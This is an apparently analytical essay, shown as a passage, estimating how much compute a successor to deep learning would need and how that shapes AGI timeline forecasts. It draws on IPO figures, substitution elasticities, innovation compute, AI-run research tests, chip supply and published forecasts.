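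The newest figures come from the prospectus that Anthropic published in October 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of the year. At most 27% of this went to serving customers, about the same share as at OpenAI in 2024. At least 66%, or $5.9 billion, went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models, about five times as much as a year earlier. This total doesn't separate final training runs from experiments, so it is only an upper limit on experiment compute.

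### Can more researchers make up for scarce compute?

A company short of compute could hire more people, or run more AI researchers, to design its experiments more carefully. Moravec and Hanson argued about this trade-off in 1998 without any data. Economists describe it with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. If a company does a fixed amount of research at the lowest cost, *σ* is the percentage by which its ratio of compute to researchers changes when their relative price changes by 1%.

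Suppose the price of compute halves while wages stay the same. If *σ* is 2, the company will use four times as much compute per researcher. If *σ* is 0.5, it will use only 1.4 times as much, because extra compute is a poor replacement for people. If *σ* is 0, the amount of compute per researcher won't change.

The same number determines what happens when researchers become plentiful and compute doesn't. A standard formula, here with equal weight on both inputs, is:

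research effort = (½ × compute^*ρ* + ½ × researchers^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1) / *σ*

If compute stays at 1 and the number of researchers grows from 1, research effort grows as follows:

| Researchers | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 1 | *σ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |
| No limit | 2 | No limit | No limit |

If *σ* is 0.5, even a million AI researchers couldn't double the company's research effort. This is what people mean when they say compute will be a bottleneck.

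Weighting staff and compute equally probably overstates how much staff contribute. Epoch AI found that MiniMax spent about three times as much on R&D compute as on all its staff in the first nine months of 2025. If the company divided its spending well between the two, 1% more staff would increase its research effort by about 0.25%.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure *σ* from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company picked the cheapest mix of people and compute for the research it wanted, and looked at how compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of a FLOP.

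They ran the calculation in two ways, counting research compute either in FLOP or in the number of experiments near the size of a frontier run. If a company's research compute and the compute used by each frontier run both grow tenfold, the company has ten times as many FLOP for research but can still run only the same number of frontier-sized experiments.

Measuring compute in FLOP gave a *σ* of 2.58, which means that researchers can easily replace compute. Measuring it in frontier-sized experiments gave −0.10. A negative *σ* is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A *σ* of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

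The answers differ because FLOP became much cheaper relative to wages while frontier-sized experiments became more expensive. Over the same period, companies shifted their spending from staff to compute. This shift suggests that compute can replace people if companies were responding to cheaper FLOP, but that companies can't do without compute if they spent more on it despite the rising cost of experiments.

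Whitfill and Wu note a problem with the count in FLOP. If it were the right measure, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed *σ*, but it changed *σ* enormously. The count in frontier-sized experiments has a serious problem too. Nobody publishes research compute year by year, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of frontier-sized experiments a company could run never changed. A true ratio of nine to one, as Epoch AI's breakdown suggests, would not affect the estimate so long as it stayed constant, but if the ratio changed much over the decade, the estimate could be badly wrong. With 27 observations from four companies, neither result should change anyone's view much.

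*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also calls the evidence mixed, because it is unclear whether useful experiments have to grow along with frontier runs. For a successor to deep learning, the answer depends on its scale threshold. If the threshold is low, as the transformer's was, the count in FLOP is more relevant and clever people can make up for a lack of compute, but they probably can't if the threshold is close to the size of a frontier run.

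### What known inventions took to develop

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025), who works at MIRI, estimated more directly how much compute it takes to develop new methods. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, including those carried over from earlier versions of these models. For each one, he checked the original paper and, where it gave enough detail, added up the compute for every model its researchers had trained.

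The transformer paper's experiments took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP altogether, only about twice as much as training its largest model. FlashAttention, which calculates attention faster on a GPU, took 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Nine of the 36 methods took hardly any FLOP, often because they only rearranged calculations whose results researchers already knew. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. For example, ZeRO, which spreads the training of one model over many chips, needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

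Barnett estimated that a legal limit on compute equal to GPT-2's training compute would still have allowed about half of these innovations, as would a limit of eight H100s per project. He concluded that such limits alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Researchers under a limit would have been more careful with their compute, so the limits would probably have blocked fewer innovations than he estimated.

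Excluding innovations that took hardly any compute, the compute used to develop a new innovation has grown about 2.5-fold a year. The amount of compute a dollar buys has grown only 1.3-fold a year, so researchers must be spending more. But frontier training runs have grown fivefold a year, so the fraction of a frontier run that a typical published innovation takes has roughly halved each year. This counts against the idea that useful experiments must grow as fast as the largest models. If the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP, a five-hundredth of what xAI used to train Grok 4.

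However, published papers rarely mention the experiments that failed. Barnett also left out later tests of whether an innovation still helped in larger models, and he couldn't include anything that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google kept secret. He therefore treats his totals as a lower limit on the compute researchers used, though they might have managed with less.

Failed experiments alone are unlikely to explain the gap between these papers and the companies' budgets. At $2 for an hour on an H100 and 40% of its peak speed, the $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent on R&D outside its final runs would buy about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 80 million times what the transformer paper took. Even if every success of that paper's size came with a thousand equally large failures, OpenAI could have paid for about 80,000 successes. Most of the money probably goes toward making known methods work in ever larger models.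 A company looking for a completely different method wouldn't need to match that spending at first, but it might once it found one worth scaling up.

### AI systems as researchers

AI could speed up the search by doing some of the research itself. AI companies report large gains, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several of their claims. Anthropic staff said in a survey that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic also reports that its engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It compared the model's decisions about what to do next in a research project with those of human researchers, and found the model's better 64% of the time. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold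 in six months.

Writing more code doesn't necessarily mean making more progress, and people are bad at judging how much time a tool saves them. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran one of the few independent tests, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data that a model for tables of numbers learned from. For each question, Claude had six days, a $3,000 budget for running the model, and GPUs for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded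 the result like a conference submission.

Claude did all the engineering, including repairing broken GPU environments and running hundreds of experiments. It also read the literature and proposed hypotheses much like those the human authors had started with. But those authors gave its finished papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. In the persona project, Claude had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the other project, a few signals failed on small datasets and Claude concluded that no useful signal existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". When its own automated reviewer objected to the experimental design, Claude mostly added caveats.

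In both projects Claude also left more than half of its budget for running the model unspent, so compute didn't limit its progress. It dropped its most ambitious ideas after weak tests, which is how a researcher would miss a method that works only above a certain scale.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, but stronger models have come out since. Still, the result makes it seem unlikely that AI systems of mid-2026 could take over the search for a new paradigm.

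AI has done much better when a program can score every attempt. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which repeatedly modifies programs and keeps the best ones, found improvements that cut LLM training time by 1%. Kirgis and colleagues list other examples, including agents that beat a human record for training a small GPT-2-level model quickly. These are refinements of existing methods. The best-known attempts at open-ended research have produced some accepted papers, but developers can submit many papers and report only the successes. Acceptance also depends partly on who reviews the paper. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that about half the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

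A search that uses a fixed score can still find something new. A program could score systems by how few attempts they need to learn an unfamiliar video game, which is close to the test Cotra proposed for general learners that need little compute. AI agents could then try thousands of strange designs without good judgement about any of them. Such a search would use a lot of experiment compute, as evolution did, and would find only designs that score well.

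### Can the feedback sustain itself?

If AI speeds up AI research, the better AI that results could speed it up again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads this loop as the core of Anthropic's business plan. Cunningham and colleagues worked out how strong the loop would have to be for progress to keep accelerating with a fixed number of people and chips.

They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score on which Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Opus 4.7. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they assumed that 1% more effort eventually makes algorithms 1% more efficient. In Epoch AI's data, 1% more efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. For a one-point gain to produce another point, it must therefore raise research effort by about 15%.

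Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8. If its staff became four times as productive over that period, each point corresponded to a 9% increase in productivity (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). At that rate, a one-point gain leads to a little over half a point more, which leads to about a third of a point more, and so on until the effect becomes negligible.

This conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Ho now guesses, and nothing else changes, the threshold drops to about 7% and the loop already sustains itself. But the 9% is probably too high, because the survey figure is doubtful and people's work is only one part of research. Cunningham and colleagues expect the value of each point to keep rising as models improve, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

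A shortage of compute could still stop AI systems from speeding up AI research. If AI researchers need more experiments to be useful, each further improvement in them will add less once there are many of them and too few chips to run their experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves experiment compute out of its model but acknowledges that a shortage of it could hold back progress. Many past gains also depended on training runs getting larger, so better algorithms might not help much if training runs stopped growing.

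The loop might also improve only some parts of AI. Suppose that training has two stages, each taking half of the compute, and that AI researchers can improve only one of them. Even if they cut that stage's compute to zero, the whole run will still take half as much compute as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", because AI will be better at tuning things that are easy to measure. They think it may be worse at finding the kind of breakthrough that would let a model learn efficiently in a new environment, which many doubters of LLMs think is missing. But they say an AI system trying to improve its benchmark scores might stumble on such a method anyway.

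### The budgets of companies that expect something else

Some researchers have left the large companies to look for alternatives. Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence had raised $3 billion by late 2025. LeCun's AMI Labs, which wants to build systems that learn how the physical world behaves, reportedly raised about $1 billion in its first funding round, in 2026. At the rate Anthropic spent on R&D compute in the first half of 2026, $3 billion would pay for about three months and $1 billion for about one.

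Suppose that each company spends half its money on compute, again at $2 an hour:

| | AMI Labs | Safe Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Experiments the size of Byrnes's estimate for training an AGI (2 × 10²² FLOP) | 18,000 | 54,000 |
| Experiments the size of GPT-3 | 1,200 | 3,600 |
| Runs the size of Grok 4 | Less than 1 | 2 |

These budgets make sense for founders who expect their ideas to show promise at the scale of GPT-3 or below, rather than only in frontier-scale runs.

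But the amount a start-up raises depends on what investors will pay, and founders can ask for more once they have a result. A small first budget is therefore consistent with a method that takes little compute to discover and a great deal to train. Researchers who expect the next idea to need enormous experiments also have good reason to stay at Google or OpenAI, so the founders of small companies are not a representative sample of opinion in the field. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and some of that could also go to unusual ideas. If AMI Labs or Safe Superintelligence, before it had any customers, signed compute contracts anywhere near the roughly $800 billion that Anthropic has agreed to, that would be stronger evidence that the search itself takes a lot of compute.

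## How the answer changes forecasts of AGI

If today's methods can't reach AGI, somebody must find the missing idea, and some developer must be able to afford the compute it needs. The later of these two dates sets the pace, and the developer then needs time to scale the method up:

date of AGI = the later of (idea found, compute affordable) + time to scale up

The wait for the missing method and the wait for enough compute to use it both start today and run at the same time. Suppose the method needs 1,000 times as much compute as today's largest runs, and those runs keep growing fivefold a year. They would then be large enough in 4.3 years. If somebody finds the method in two years, the shortage of compute adds another 2.3. If finding it takes ten years, enough compute will have been available for more than five, and the method's compute requirement will have caused no delay. A successor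 that needs more compute therefore delays AGI only if it is found before runs are large enough. One that needs less compute than existing runs adds no such delay, whenever it is found.

### How long the compute takes

The wait for compute is the logarithm of the required increase divided by the logarithm of yearly growth:

| Yearly growth | Years to 10× | Years to 1,000× | Years to 1,000,000× |
|---|---|---|---|
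| 15× (compute 5×, methods 3×) | 0.9 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 5× | 1.4 | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| 3× | 2.1 | 6.3 | 12.6 |
| 2× | 3.3 | 10 | 20 |
| 1.5× | 5.7 | 17 | 34 |

The top row is too optimistic for a new paradigm, because nobody can improve a method before somebody has found it. Threefold algorithmic progress should count only from the date of the idea. For a method that first needs 1,000 times today's largest runs, and then needs three times less each year, the earliest possible dates are:

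| Idea found after | Compute grows 5× a year | 2× a year | 1.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 2 years | 3.4 | 5.1 | 6.1 |
| 5 years | 5 | 6.9 | 8.2 |
| 10 years | 10 | 10 | 11.9 |

With that much progress in methods, AGI arrives less than five years after the idea, even if hardware improves very slowly. Without that progress, hardware growth of 1.5-fold a year means a wait of 17 years from today. Forecasts therefore depend as much on how fast researchers improve a new method as on the supply of chips, and there is little evidence about how fast that would be. 80,000 Hours notes that gains come especially fast at the start of a paradigm, as when OpenAI showed results from o3 three months after o1. But much of the measured progress in language models came from better text or from old ideas that became more useful as training runs grew, and a different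 method might benefit from neither.

### When compute growth slows

The fivefold figure is for the largest training runs. Total compute for training and running AI grows only threefold a year, according to 80,000 Hours, which expects AI companies to keep up at least that pace until 2028. Money is not the tightest limit. Google, Microsoft and Meta are spending tens of billions of dollars on clusters that in 2028 could train a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute. Another hundredfold increase would cost trillions, comparable to what investors put into railways during the Industrial Revolution. AI companies could afford even that if their revenue reached trillions.

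Chip production is harder to expand. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes all the leading AI chips, and until recently it used most of its advanced capacity for phones, so AI chip production could grow much faster than total production. AI now takes about half of that capacity, so after one more doubling, growth will depend on how quickly TSMC can build new factories. Those factories need lithography machines, which print the circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones. At maximum output, ASML might support only 20% annual growth in world chip production from 2029. If chips also become 30% more efficient each year, computing power would grow by a factor of about 1.5 to 1.6 a year (1.2 × 1.3).

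Electricity is another constraint. AI chips will use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028 even if sales stay at their present level, and ten times as many chips would need 40% or more.

These limits could loosen if enough revenue were at stake. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times the usual price for it. TSMC has spent only $150 billion on new plant and equipment in five years, which is small compared with that revenue. Still, many forecasters expect a slowdown after 2028.

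If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year for two more years and 1.5-fold a year after that, a thousandfold increase takes eleven years, until around 2038. It would take 4.3 years if fivefold growth continued. If growth is only threefold a year before the slowdown, the thousandfold increase takes until around 2040.

People who think LLMs will stall have a further reason to expect compute to grow slowly. In the pessimistic case that 80,000 Hours describes, AI automates the tasks a program can check but gets stuck on the rest. Revenue then stops growing, free models catch up with the paid ones, and companies struggle to raise money for bigger data centres. AGI would also need a new idea in this case, so a sceptic about LLMs shouldn't assume that compute will keep growing as it did during the LLM boom. A slump would badly delay a successor that needs a lot of compute,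 but it would hardly affect one that needs little, whose inventors might even rent idle chips more cheaply.

### When the search needs compute too

The date when people discover the idea is independent of the date when there is enough compute to use it only if they can find the idea with small experiments. If the idea works only at large scale, a slowdown in compute growth delays both dates.

Suppose a company's research budget currently buys enough compute for ten frontier runs a year. A trial of a new method is informative only if it uses at least as much compute as 100 frontier runs, and the company will need 50 trials to find the right method. The search therefore needs the compute of 5,000 frontier runs, which would take 500 years to buy at the present budget. It would take 4.2 years if the budget grew fivefold a year, and 13 years if it grew 1.5-fold a year.

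Better judgement about what to try saves more time when compute grows slowly. A company that needs five trials instead of 50 saves 1.4 years if compute grows fivefold a year and 5.6 years if it grows 1.5-fold. These inputs are invented, and past breakthroughs needed far smaller trials.

### Testing the Lindy argument

Astral Codex Ten argued in May 2026 that AGI need not be far off even if it requires a missing paradigm. The argument used Lindy's rule, which assumes that today is equally likely to be any point in the wait between two comparable advances. On that assumption, there is a 25% chance that we are already in the last quarter of the wait. Since the wait began in 2017, nine years ago, this means a 25% chance that the next advance will come within three years.

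Other starting points give very different answers:

| Last comparable advance | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 8 months | 2 years |
| Transformer, 2017 | 3 years | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 5.3 years | 16 years |
| First neural networks that learned, about 1958 | 23 years | 68 years |

Nobody will know which row to use until someone finds the missing idea. Alexander's reason for ruling out the bottom row is that the brain is a neural network, so AGI will very likely use neural networks too. But someone who expects AGI to also need structured reasoning could accept this and still think the missing part is as fundamental as neural networks were.

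He considers the rule an upper bound on the wait. The number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace, and AI systems will soon add to it. He admits that easy ideas run out, but says that growth in the number of researchers usually offsets this, so advances keep coming at about the same intervals.

We can test whether ideas get harder to find by counting the papers published between advances instead of the years. 80,000 Hours reports that the number of machine-learning papers published each year has doubled about every two years. At that rate, the field will publish about as many papers in the next two years as it has in its whole history. Lindy's rule applied to papers would then give at least an even chance of an advance of any size within about two years, including one as fundamental as neural networks. It would have given the same forecast in every earlier year in which the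 field was growing that fast, but such advances have been much rarer. So ideas do get harder to find, and growth in research has at best kept the intervals between advances steady. If that growth slows in the early 2030s because talented people are in short supply, the intervals should lengthen, and Lindy's rule applied to years would predict advances too early. AI systems that do research could prevent this slowdown, but only if they are good at finding new paradigms.

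A simple alternative to Lindy's rule is to assume that fundamental advances come at a constant rate. At about one per decade, the chance of an advance is 26% within three years, nearly the same as Alexander's figure, and 63% within ten. But AGI may need more than one. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, one participant holds that a very strong mind takes many algorithmic ideas, which evolution found through a very rich search. If AGI needs two advances and the second builds on the first, the chance of having both is 4% within three years and 26% within ten. Five such advances would take fifty years on average. Arguing that AGI needs several advances is a better reply to Alexander than claiming that the next one will be late, because it accepts his rate of progress and still gives a long timeline.

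Alexander's quick scale-up requires a method that fits within the compute of existing data centres and runs well on their chips. The transformer met both conditions. A sparse, brain-like network might need new chips, which take two to three years to develop.

He adds that laboratories have little reason to pursue other paradigms while LLMs still improve with scale. When that improvement stops, he expects a few months of confusion while they try proposals that "they already have lying around", and then progress to resume. This fits what happened in 2024, when reasoning models took over just as people were losing faith in pretraining. Laboratories could also use today's clusters to test many methods that looked useless in small trials. But a few months is enough only if one of the existing proposals is right and works with less compute than a frontier training run uses. Neural networks existed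 for decades before AlexNet, and for much of that time no laboratory could have tested them properly.

### The chance of AGI if language models stall

In a 2025 comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, Cole Wyeth argued that the success of LLMs is the only reason anyone expects AGI very soon. If progress in LLMs stalls, he saw no compelling reason to expect a much better paradigm within five or ten years. He pointed out that neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the brain's core algorithm, if there is one.

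Another commenter replied that compute is an independent reason to expect AGI soon. A human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ FLOP in a lifetime. That much compute cost about $200,000 at the time, and the commenter expected it to cost about $30,000 five years later. Researchers can therefore run many experiments at that scale for the first time, as well as much larger training runs. The commenter thought compute alone couldn't justify more than about a 25% chance of AGI within ten years, and settled on around 20% if progress with LLMs stalls.

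Wyeth asked why the compute requirement should be near that of one lifetime rather than closer, in orders of magnitude, to what evolution used. The commenter gave that possibility less weight because evolution seems inefficient. Wyeth answered that evolution also had far more data than one lifetime provides. They eventually agreed that both possibilities deserve some weight, and weren't sure they disagreed about anything else.

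The two-date rule shows what a figure like 20% requires. Assume that the compute requirement is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between 3 × 10²³ FLOP and Cotra's evolution estimate of 10⁴¹. If the largest affordable run starts at the 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP that Colossus 2 could perform in a hundred days, and grows fivefold a year for two years and 1.5-fold a year after that, it reaches about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in four years and 3 × 10³⁰ in ten. The chance that the largest run meets the requirement is then 34% after four years and 40% after ten.

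Then use Lindy's rule for the idea, and allow two years to scale it up. If the idea and the compute are independent, the chances of AGI from a new paradigm are:

| Last comparable advance | Within 4 years, existing compute enough | Within 4 years, compute uncertain | Within 10 years, existing compute enough | Within 10 years, compute uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2017 | 18% | 6% | 47% | 19% |
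| Deep learning, 2010 | 11% | 4% | 33% | 13% |
| Multi-layer perceptron, 1967 | 3% | 1% | 12% | 5% |

The commenter's 20% is close to the top right-hand figure, so it is reasonable for someone who thinks one more idea as big as the transformer would be enough, but too high for someone who thinks AI took a wrong turn much earlier. The spread of compute requirements is crude and ignores any improvements to the method after its discovery. Including them would raise the figures in the "uncertain" columns somewhat.

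Forecasts of AGI depend more on how big the missing idea is than on how much compute it needs. Uncertainty about compute reduces the chance of AGI within ten years by a factor of 2.5, while assuming that the last comparable advance came in 1967 rather than 2017 reduces it by a factor of four.

Either answer has a limited effect on short timelines. Suppose someone gives today's methods a 30% chance of reaching AGI within four years. If they also believe that, should those methods fall short, a breakthrough as big as the transformer would be enough and could run on existing compute, the total rises to about 43%. If the compute requirement is uncertain, the total is 34%. If the new method needs 1,000 times the compute of today's largest runs and doesn't improve, the total stays at 30%. A high probability of AGI by 2030 therefore has to come mainly from confidence in current methods, or in AI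 systems that find the missing ideas themselves.

### What published forecasts assume

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, expects AI systems to find those ideas. 80,000 Hours reports that the project's forecasters expect an "automated coder" around 2027 to 2030, and AI that beats human experts at almost all intellectual tasks one to three years later. They estimate that AI tools have already made programmers at AI companies about twice as productive. If the trend continues, those programmers will be 20 times as productive in 2028 as they would be without AI, which the group's modelling suggests is enough to speed up AI research noticeably.

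In the two-date rule, automated research brings forward the date of the idea. Suppose human researchers would need nine more years, and AI triples the pace of discovery after the first two. The remaining seven years shrink to 2.3, and the idea arrives in a little over four years. The supply of chips doesn't speed up in the same way, because factories and power stations still take years to build. Automated research could bring the compute date forward only by making the new method more efficient. So this route to AGI depends on the successor to LLMs needing fairly little compute, or on LLMs needing no successor.

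Byrnes rejects the first step. In *Foom & Doom 1* he expects LLMs to help find the next paradigm only as much as programming libraries and search engines do. His own forecast, from mid-2025, is "probably 5 to 25 years", or about 2030 to 2050. To people who think this is too soon, he points out that the field went from no LLMs in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023. Those five years included building huge data centres and training many experts, which he thinks the next paradigm won't have to wait for. To people who think it is too late, he says that progress towards a brain-like algorithm doesn't look fast enough for an earlier date, and that nobody can confidently rule out 2050. He expects AGI to need less compute than the other forecasters here do, but his forecast isn't the earliest, because it depends on when someone finds the right idea rather than on compute.

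Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI must first be able to learn on the job, but in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) he still expects real AGI "in the next decade or two". LeCun has doubts about LLMs but is even more optimistic about the date. 80,000 Hours quotes him as saying in 2025 that human-level AI is "several years" away, not centuries and perhaps not even decades.

Compute matters much more to the case for long timelines that Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu make in the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. They ask how many core abilities AI still lacks before it could have a very broad effect, such as making the economy grow ten times faster, and how many it gained over the past 10 or 15 years. In ten of those years, developers scaled up compute by about nine or ten orders of magnitude. Erdil and Besiroglu reject the simplest extrapolation, from the tiny share of the economy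 that AI has automated, which would put full automation centuries away.

Their argument gives a long timeline if the missing abilities need a similar increase in compute, since growth can't continue at the old rate. Another nine orders of magnitude would take 13 years if compute grows fivefold each year, 30 years if it doubles, and about 50 years if it grows 1.5-fold. But a new idea could supply several abilities at once with little extra compute, and better methods shorten all three times. If methods also improve threefold each year, even 1.5-fold growth in compute gives the equivalent of nine orders of magnitude in about 14 years. The case for a long timeline therefore assumes that the missing abilities are many and separate, and that more compute is what makes them achievable.

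| Forecast | Approximate date | Source of any missing idea | Role of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 2028 to 2033 | Largely automated AI research | Growth slows gradually |
| *Foom & Doom 1* | 2030 to 2050 | Researchers who work on the brain's algorithm | Almost none |
| Sutskever | 2030 to 2045 | A new age of research | Moderate for the search |
| *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* | By 2035 to 2045 | A way to learn on the job | Not the main obstacle |
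| *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* | Around 2055 | Several further abilities | Central |

The dates in the table are not strictly comparable, because Byrnes is forecasting a system that could build a billion-dollar company without help, while Sutskever's range is for a system that learns as well as a person. But lower compute requirements don't consistently go with earlier forecasts. The earliest forecast comes from people who think current methods can start the process that leads to AGI, and the forecast for the successor to deep learning that needs the least compute has one of the widest ranges.

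Surveys don't settle which assumption is right. In a 2025 survey by AAAI, a scientific society for AI, about three quarters of respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. That supports the view that an idea is missing, but it doesn't show when the idea will come or how much compute it will take. Someone who shares the majority's doubt could still expect AGI on any date in the table.

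### By about 2030, or much later

80,000 Hours argues that AI will either reach AGI by around 2030 or slow down significantly, so that the yearly chance of reaching AGI falls sharply after 2028 to 2032. For example, if the compute AGI needs is equally likely to fall in any of the next ten orders of magnitude, the chance of reaching it in a given year depends on how much of that range developers cover that year. Fivefold yearly growth in compute covers 0.7 orders of magnitude, or 7% of the range. If growth slows to 1.5-fold, developers cover 0.18 orders of magnitude, or 1.8%, and the yearly chance falls to about a quarter.

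The number of researchers can't keep growing at its current rate either. OpenAI went from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in early 2025. 80,000 Hours thinks that once compute and staff both grow more slowly, progress that used to take two years might take five to seven.

This argument applies well to methods that improve mainly with compute, and to ideas whose benefits appear only in large trials. It is weaker for ideas that existing computers could already test. When compute growth slows, researchers will still have those computers and can use them to test ideas they had no time for during the boom. If compute stopped growing in 2030, someone could still find a low-compute successor to deep learning in 2033. The chance of finding one in a given year would fall only to the extent that fewer people were looking or the good ideas had run out. A slump in LLMs might even raise that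 chance by leading researchers to try other approaches.

80,000 Hours also gives probabilities that are less divided than the slogan suggests. It puts very roughly 40% on transformative AI in the next few years, 30% on a medium scenario before 2036, and 30% on everything else, and says each could easily move by 25 percentage points. In the medium scenario, which covers the years just after the supposed deadline, AI is already close to being transformative when growth slows, and it still becomes transformative.

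### A late idea that needs little compute

Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg have pointed out that an idea that comes late and needs little compute would cause an abrupt change, so long timelines may not give much warning. Computers keep improving until the idea comes, and developers can then use far more compute than the method needs.

*Foom & Doom 1* estimates that training an AGI would take 2 × 10²² FLOP. The Colossus 2 data centre could perform 250,000 times that in a hundred days. If the AGI can run on a single gaming card, the data centre could run at least 1.5 million copies. Byrnes therefore expects the new paradigm to go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence in two years at most, and possibly within a single training run. He thinks its developers may not release a product before then, because they would need little money for chips and their engineers would be more useful improving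 the method.

The commenter who expects early versions to be inefficient estimates from DeepMind's self-taught Go programs that going from a skilled human player to far above the best one took about 30 to 300 times as much compute. The commenter expects slower returns for AI that matches top human experts. At the rate the commenter gives, the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times as much compute.

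If the first human-level system needs the largest run anyone can afford, and compute grows fivefold a year, a 30-fold increase takes two years, a 300-fold increase three and a half, and a 40,000-fold increase almost seven. Better methods could shorten all of these times. If Byrnes is right about the compute, one existing data centre has enough spare capacity to cover even the 40,000-fold increase immediately.

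Critics commenting on Byrnes's post dispute that a good idea would lead straight to a finished method. They argue that a weak early version might work best in combination with LLMs, so that it improves existing products and continues existing trends. The brain's algorithm might also consist of, say, 20 separate innovations, each hard to work out. Evolution could only keep changes that helped at the time, so a copy with only some of the innovations should already do something useful. Byrnes replies that a partial copy might be useful, but that nobody would notice until it could do something LLMs can't, and by then most of the work would be done. He also doubts that parts of the brain's method would improve LLMs, because he thinks LLM developers already know about every part except the crucial one.

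A successor to deep learning that needed more compute would arrive with more warning. If the compute a developer can afford grows fivefold a year, then two years before it could afford the full system, it could afford one trained with a twenty-fifth of the compute. Outsiders would see both the weaker system and the construction of a larger data centre. A breakthrough in 2040 that needs little compute could therefore come with less warning than one in 2028 that needs a lot.
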